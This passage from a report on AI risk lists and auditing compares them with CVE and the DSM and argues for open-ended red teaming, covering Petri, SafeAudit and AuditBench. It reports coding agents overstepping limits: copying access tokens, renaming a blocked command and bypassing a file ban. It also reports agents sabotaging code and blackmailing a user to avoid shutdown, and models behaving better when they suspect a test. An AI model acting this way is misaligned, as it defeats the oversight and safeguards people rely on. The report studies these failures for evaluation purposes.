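| Computer security (ATT&CK) | A common way to explain attacks | Mixed for developers, clearer for buyers | Incomplete after at least 4 years | Warnings from MITRE and researchers, with limited effect |

Unlike the radiologists who missed a breast mass, GE's nuclear engineers and the psychiatric researchers who studied schizophrenia knew about the neglected problems in their fields long before anyone corrected the lists. But they could not get regulators and funders to give an unlisted problem the same weight as a listed one.

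An AI laboratory could have the same difficulty, as OpenAI did when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers were uneasy about it. More open-ended testing might not have changed that decision.

CVE's success suggests that a list does less harm when people use it mainly to name things. The comparison is imperfect, however, because CVE's entries are also much narrower than those of the other lists. A new software flaw can get its own entry without anyone having to decide how to classify it. AI hazard categories such as privacy or loss of control are more like ATT&CK's techniques or the DSM's disorders, and two laboratories can easily disagree about what belongs in them.

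The length of the delay seems to depend on who else relies on the list. MITRE could add a flaw to CVE without asking an insurer, a drug regulator or the owner of a power station to change anything. Changing the DSM's account of schizophrenia affected many kinds of decisions made by others. Most AI risk lists are still closer to CVE, but the definitions in California's and New York's laws are not, and a benchmark grade will be harder to revise once buyers write it into contracts.

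## Ways of keeping a shared list open

The people who maintain a risk list can revise it on a schedule, add categories after incidents, map it to other lists and publish what it leaves out. Regulators can also require developers to look for risks that the list doesn't name. Somebody still has to find the failures missing from the list, and open-ended testing is the main way to do that before they cause harm.

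### Numbered revisions

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to reassess their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks, at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

Changelogs matter because a revision can also weaken a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies and found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. When a company publishes no changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made a sensible adaptation or backed away from a commitment.

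Revising a test also makes its new results hard to compare with old ones. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that tests for misaligned behaviour, came out in October 2025 with 111 scenarios, and version 2.0 added 70 more three months later. If a model misbehaves in 20 of the original scenarios and none of the new ones, its failure rate falls from 18% to 11% although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the number of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour is largely arbitrary.

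Testers can keep scores comparable across versions of the list by reporting results on the original 111 scenarios separately. This takes little extra work, but scores on the old scenarios become less informative as developers prepare for them. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming, found that defence teams who know a taxonomy's risks in advance often strengthen the system against them, which makes the known categories less useful to red teamers.

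Frequent revision is therefore harder for a benchmark than for a voluntary vocabulary such as NIST's.

### Incidents that lead to new categories

In 2026 several developers reported that their coding agents took surprising and sometimes reckless steps beyond what users had asked for. One OpenAI model copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job. An Anthropic model got around a block on a command by giving the command another name. Lim and Neo (2026) report in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that both companies found such cases by monitoring their internal use of the models.

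Lim and Neo then built tests for this "overeagerness" that outsiders can run on any model. Within about a year, a failure first observed in private had become a named behaviour that others could test for. But the monitoring data remain closed to independent researchers, and many models with freely available weights have no comparable monitoring.

The EU Code requires a company to review its framework early if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company. Including near misses should help companies learn from failures before anyone is hurt.

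In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and proposes rapid-response taskforces that could update a standard between scheduled revisions. Such a taskforce would need reports that include detailed descriptions, not just a choice of existing categories.

### A duty to look beyond the named risks

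The EU Code requires signatories to look beyond its four named risks by compiling a list of others from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination and environmental harm, both of which AILuminate leaves out.

The Code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but only when a company is evaluating a risk it has already identified. A company can comply by probing for new kinds of cyberattack, for example, without searching for risks it hasn't thought of. To identify other risks, it relies mainly on sources such as incident reports, research and monitoring.

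When Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' frameworks, all twelve scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks, and nine monitored only two to four areas of risk. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red teaming might reveal new risks, but no company committed to a process for finding new areas of risk. The review covered written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. It also came out only five months after the Code, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of whether the duty works.

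### Several lists and their gaps

Labeling each record under several taxonomies at once is more precise than using an ordinary crosswalk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database does this for 2,206 proposed ways of reducing AI risk, drawn from 47 frameworks. Its five taxonomies cover, for instance, who should act and which risk the measure addresses. Users can count the measures under any taxonomy without converting totals from another.

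The team made about 11,000 classifications with help from a language model, and checked the model's labels against human reviewers. People who maintain an incident database could use the same method, and records that fit one list well but another badly would reveal gaps in the second. However, the MIT database catalogues what people have proposed, and there is no evidence yet that using it leads testers to find more failures.

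Publishing what a test leaves out takes much less work, yet only about a third of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed do so. Companies are no better at explaining their omissions, with only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scoring above 10% for this in Stelling and colleagues' review. Cohere excludes AI that acts autonomously or copies itself because it considers the methods used to study the danger immature. That makes the risk uncertain, which hardly justifies no longer looking for it.

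Statements about what a list leaves out should be specific, because general warnings had little effect in the fault-tree experiment. Yu and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak benchmark that explicitly excludes manipulation over several messages.

### How open-ended testing works

Human red teams without assigned categories can follow up on anything odd, but skilled people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models to do the searching.

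With Petri, a researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, while the model under test responds over many turns. A judge model scores each conversation, and people review the most worrying ones. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

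Petri's seeds and its 38 scoring dimensions form a list of their own. *Distill to Detect* (2026) found that the standard version of Petri underreports models' hidden preferences because its seeds and scores target other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers had to replace both. An auditor can invent many ways to bring about a failure and still miss a kind of failure it wasn't asked to score.

Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by brainstorming widely before writing seeds, drawing on real incidents and including behaviour that only future models might show. It also invites outsiders to contribute.

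Other methods rely less on a list of harms. In model-written evaluations, a language model writes large numbers of test questions, and researchers look for surprising patterns in the answers. In Yu and colleagues' review, two benchmarks revealed unforeseen failures. One of them used this method, and some of the failures it revealed got worse as models grew larger.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after a change and describes the differences in words. The changed model might, for example, more often repeat the question without answering it, or invent absurd stories. Because the earlier version is the baseline, nobody has to specify the harms in advance, but the comparison would not reveal a failure that both versions share.

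### Whether it finds failures that lists miss

The most direct evidence comes from *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which measured what three safety benchmarks for agents had missed. Its system, SafeAudit, starts from the tools an agent can use. A language model generates realistic sequences of actions, such as looking up a recipient and then sending money, and identifies how each could go wrong. It then writes detailed cases with different users and circumstances. The main experiments produced 25 patterns with 20 cases each, for a total of 500 cases.

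To check whether a failure was new, the researchers derived a safety rule from each case in the existing benchmark, kept a compact set of rules that prevented all the benchmark's own failures, and added these to the agent's instructions. If the agent still behaved unsafely in a SafeAudit case, they counted the failure as one the benchmark did not cover. This check is stricter than comparing descriptions, because two failures can be described differently but need the same remedy.

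Across 12 simulated environments, more than 20% of SafeAudit's cases remained unsafe under the benchmark rules. Chen and colleagues judged about 11% of the unsafe patterns to be new.

These results are good evidence that the benchmarks were incomplete, but the 20% is a share of cases written to provoke failures, not a failure rate in ordinary use. An agent may also fail because it ignores a relevant rule, and the main experiments used small, inexpensive models that may do this more often. A language model judged safety, so some of the counted failures could be its mistakes.

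To make their tests realistic, Lim and Neo took 100 recordings of real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had an auditor model continue it. They tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. In one situation the user only asks questions, in another the agent finds a colleague's password, and in the third it encounters a file it isn't allowed to change.

A judge compared a sample of these audits with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43%, and audits that Petri created from scratch scored 29%. Realism matters because models that recognise a test may behave better than usual. But in tests for cheating on a task, Anthropic raised a similar realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often models cheated.

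The overeager behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model and the situation. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept bypassing the file protection even after an explicit written ban, while the other two models stopped. Lim and Neo checked their behavioural judges by hand, but they kept the situations narrow to get clear results. The study is therefore a very good measure of a failure recently discovered through monitoring, but it does not look for others.

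Case studies can also add to the list of known failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The previous year's report included models that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Such cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

Researchers can test auditors by planting failures for them to find. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and found that the usefulness of auditing tools varied dramatically with how the models were trained. An auditor that finds nothing may therefore be using the wrong tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

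### Splitting a test budget

An invented example shows how much time a team might reserve for open-ended search. The team has 120 hours to test a system with 100 failures, some of which are on the team's list. Every 20 hours of testing for listed failures finds half of those that remain. Open-ended search needs 40 hours to find half of the remaining unlisted failures. To keep the calculation simple, neither method finds the kind of failure the other looks for.

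If there are L listed and U unlisted failures, and the team spends x hours on listed tests and y on open-ended search, then:

failures found = L × (1 − ½^(x ÷ 20)) + U × (1 − ½^(y ÷ 40))

Suppose 20 of the 100 failures are not on the list. The best split is 80 hours of testing for listed failures and 40 hours of open-ended search, which leaves 5 listed and 10 unlisted failures undiscovered. At that point, an extra hour of either would find equally many, because open-ended search is half as fast but has twice as many failures left to find.

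| Share of failures off the list | Best number of open-ended hours | Found with the best split | Found with all 120 hours on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 90 | 89 |
| 20% | 40 | 85 | 79 |
| 50% | 67 | 76 | 49 |
| 80% | 93 | 76 | 20 |

Open-ended search hardly increases the total number of failures found if only a tenth of failures are off the list, but if half are, a team that ignores them misses more than a third of what it could have found.

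In practice the team has to guess the share. If it assumes 10% and the truth is 50%, it spends 24 hours on open-ended search and finds about 65 failures in total instead of 76. With 40 open-ended hours it would find 72, and it would lose less than one failure if the share really was 10%. Reserving about a third of the time for open-ended search is therefore fairly safe here. Even if open-ended search were half as fast, the best amount for a 20% share would fall only from 40 hours to 32.

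The team can improve its guess as it goes, using its own results and statistical estimates of unseen failures. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that tests each risk category once and then shifts its effort according to what it finds. Open-ended search could be one more category in such a system, but it would need a guaranteed minimum of effort, because otherwise the system could drop it after a few hours that happened to find nothing.

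The example treats all failures as equally serious and assigns no value to comparable results. A team that fears a rare but disastrous unlisted failure should spend more time on open-ended search than the table suggests. A team that must run an official benchmark may have less choice. If the benchmark takes 100 of the 120 hours, the team has only 20 left for other testing, whatever it believes about the list.

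### Objections and replies

One objection is that open-ended results are hard to compare. The International AI Safety Report notes that a red team's members, instructions and tools can all affect what it finds. Automated auditors have the same weakness. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the behaviour these auditors draw out can depend on the context they receive.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its tool, SimpleAudit, lets an auditor model improvise its questions but fixes the scenarios, the scoring rules and the choice of auditor and judge. Tests with eight Norwegian scenarios measured how much each part affected the scores, with a maximum possible value of 1. The values were 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, and they need not add up to 1. The model under test had the largest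 effect, but changing the auditor could still change how models compared.

Repeating the audit also helps. For ordinary safety-trained models, a single run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the nine runs came from the same ten. A bigger drawback is that Gautam and colleagues treat an audit with any changed scenario as a new test. Keeping audits comparable therefore takes much the same version control as a benchmark, and a team that wants new discoveries also has to run other searches.

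Regulators can require companies to search for unexpected risks and prove that they did, which answers another objection, that nobody can enforce an order to find such risks. The EU Code obliges companies to report how they looked for risks outside its list, and to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Schiff points out that rules about process are often easier to verify than rules about results, but can lead to box-ticking. Regulators could guard against this by testing whether a company's auditors can find a failure planted in a model, as in AuditBench.

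Critics can also point out that a category called "other" tends to stay empty. The near-zero scores for identifying unknown risks and the fault-tree experiments both support this. Open-ended work probably needs its own hours and staff. It probably also needs a requirement to write down specific candidates, since managers who generated extra causes neglected fewer of them. As an incentive, Yu and colleagues recommend a portal where outsiders can submit failures, with checks on each submission, credit for the contributor and a place in the next version of the test.

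Frequent revisions are hardest on small developers, who may have nobody to read a changelog or rebuild a test. Schiff suggests that organisations adopt standards in layers according to their capacity, and settle for a framework that is good enough. A list could likewise have a stable core that everyone tests once a year and a more frequently updated supplement for larger laboratories. The EU Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask for help with monitoring. It covers only the most advanced models, so most small developers fall outside it.

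Cheaper tools can also help, within limits. SimpleAudit runs on an organisation's own computers, and running its eight scenarios ten times takes only 80 conversations per model. But the smallest judge that Gautam and colleagues tried rated 44% of serious failures as minor or acceptable, compared with about 10% for the two larger local judges. A small developer that uses a small judge to save money could easily miss serious failures and conclude that its product is safe.
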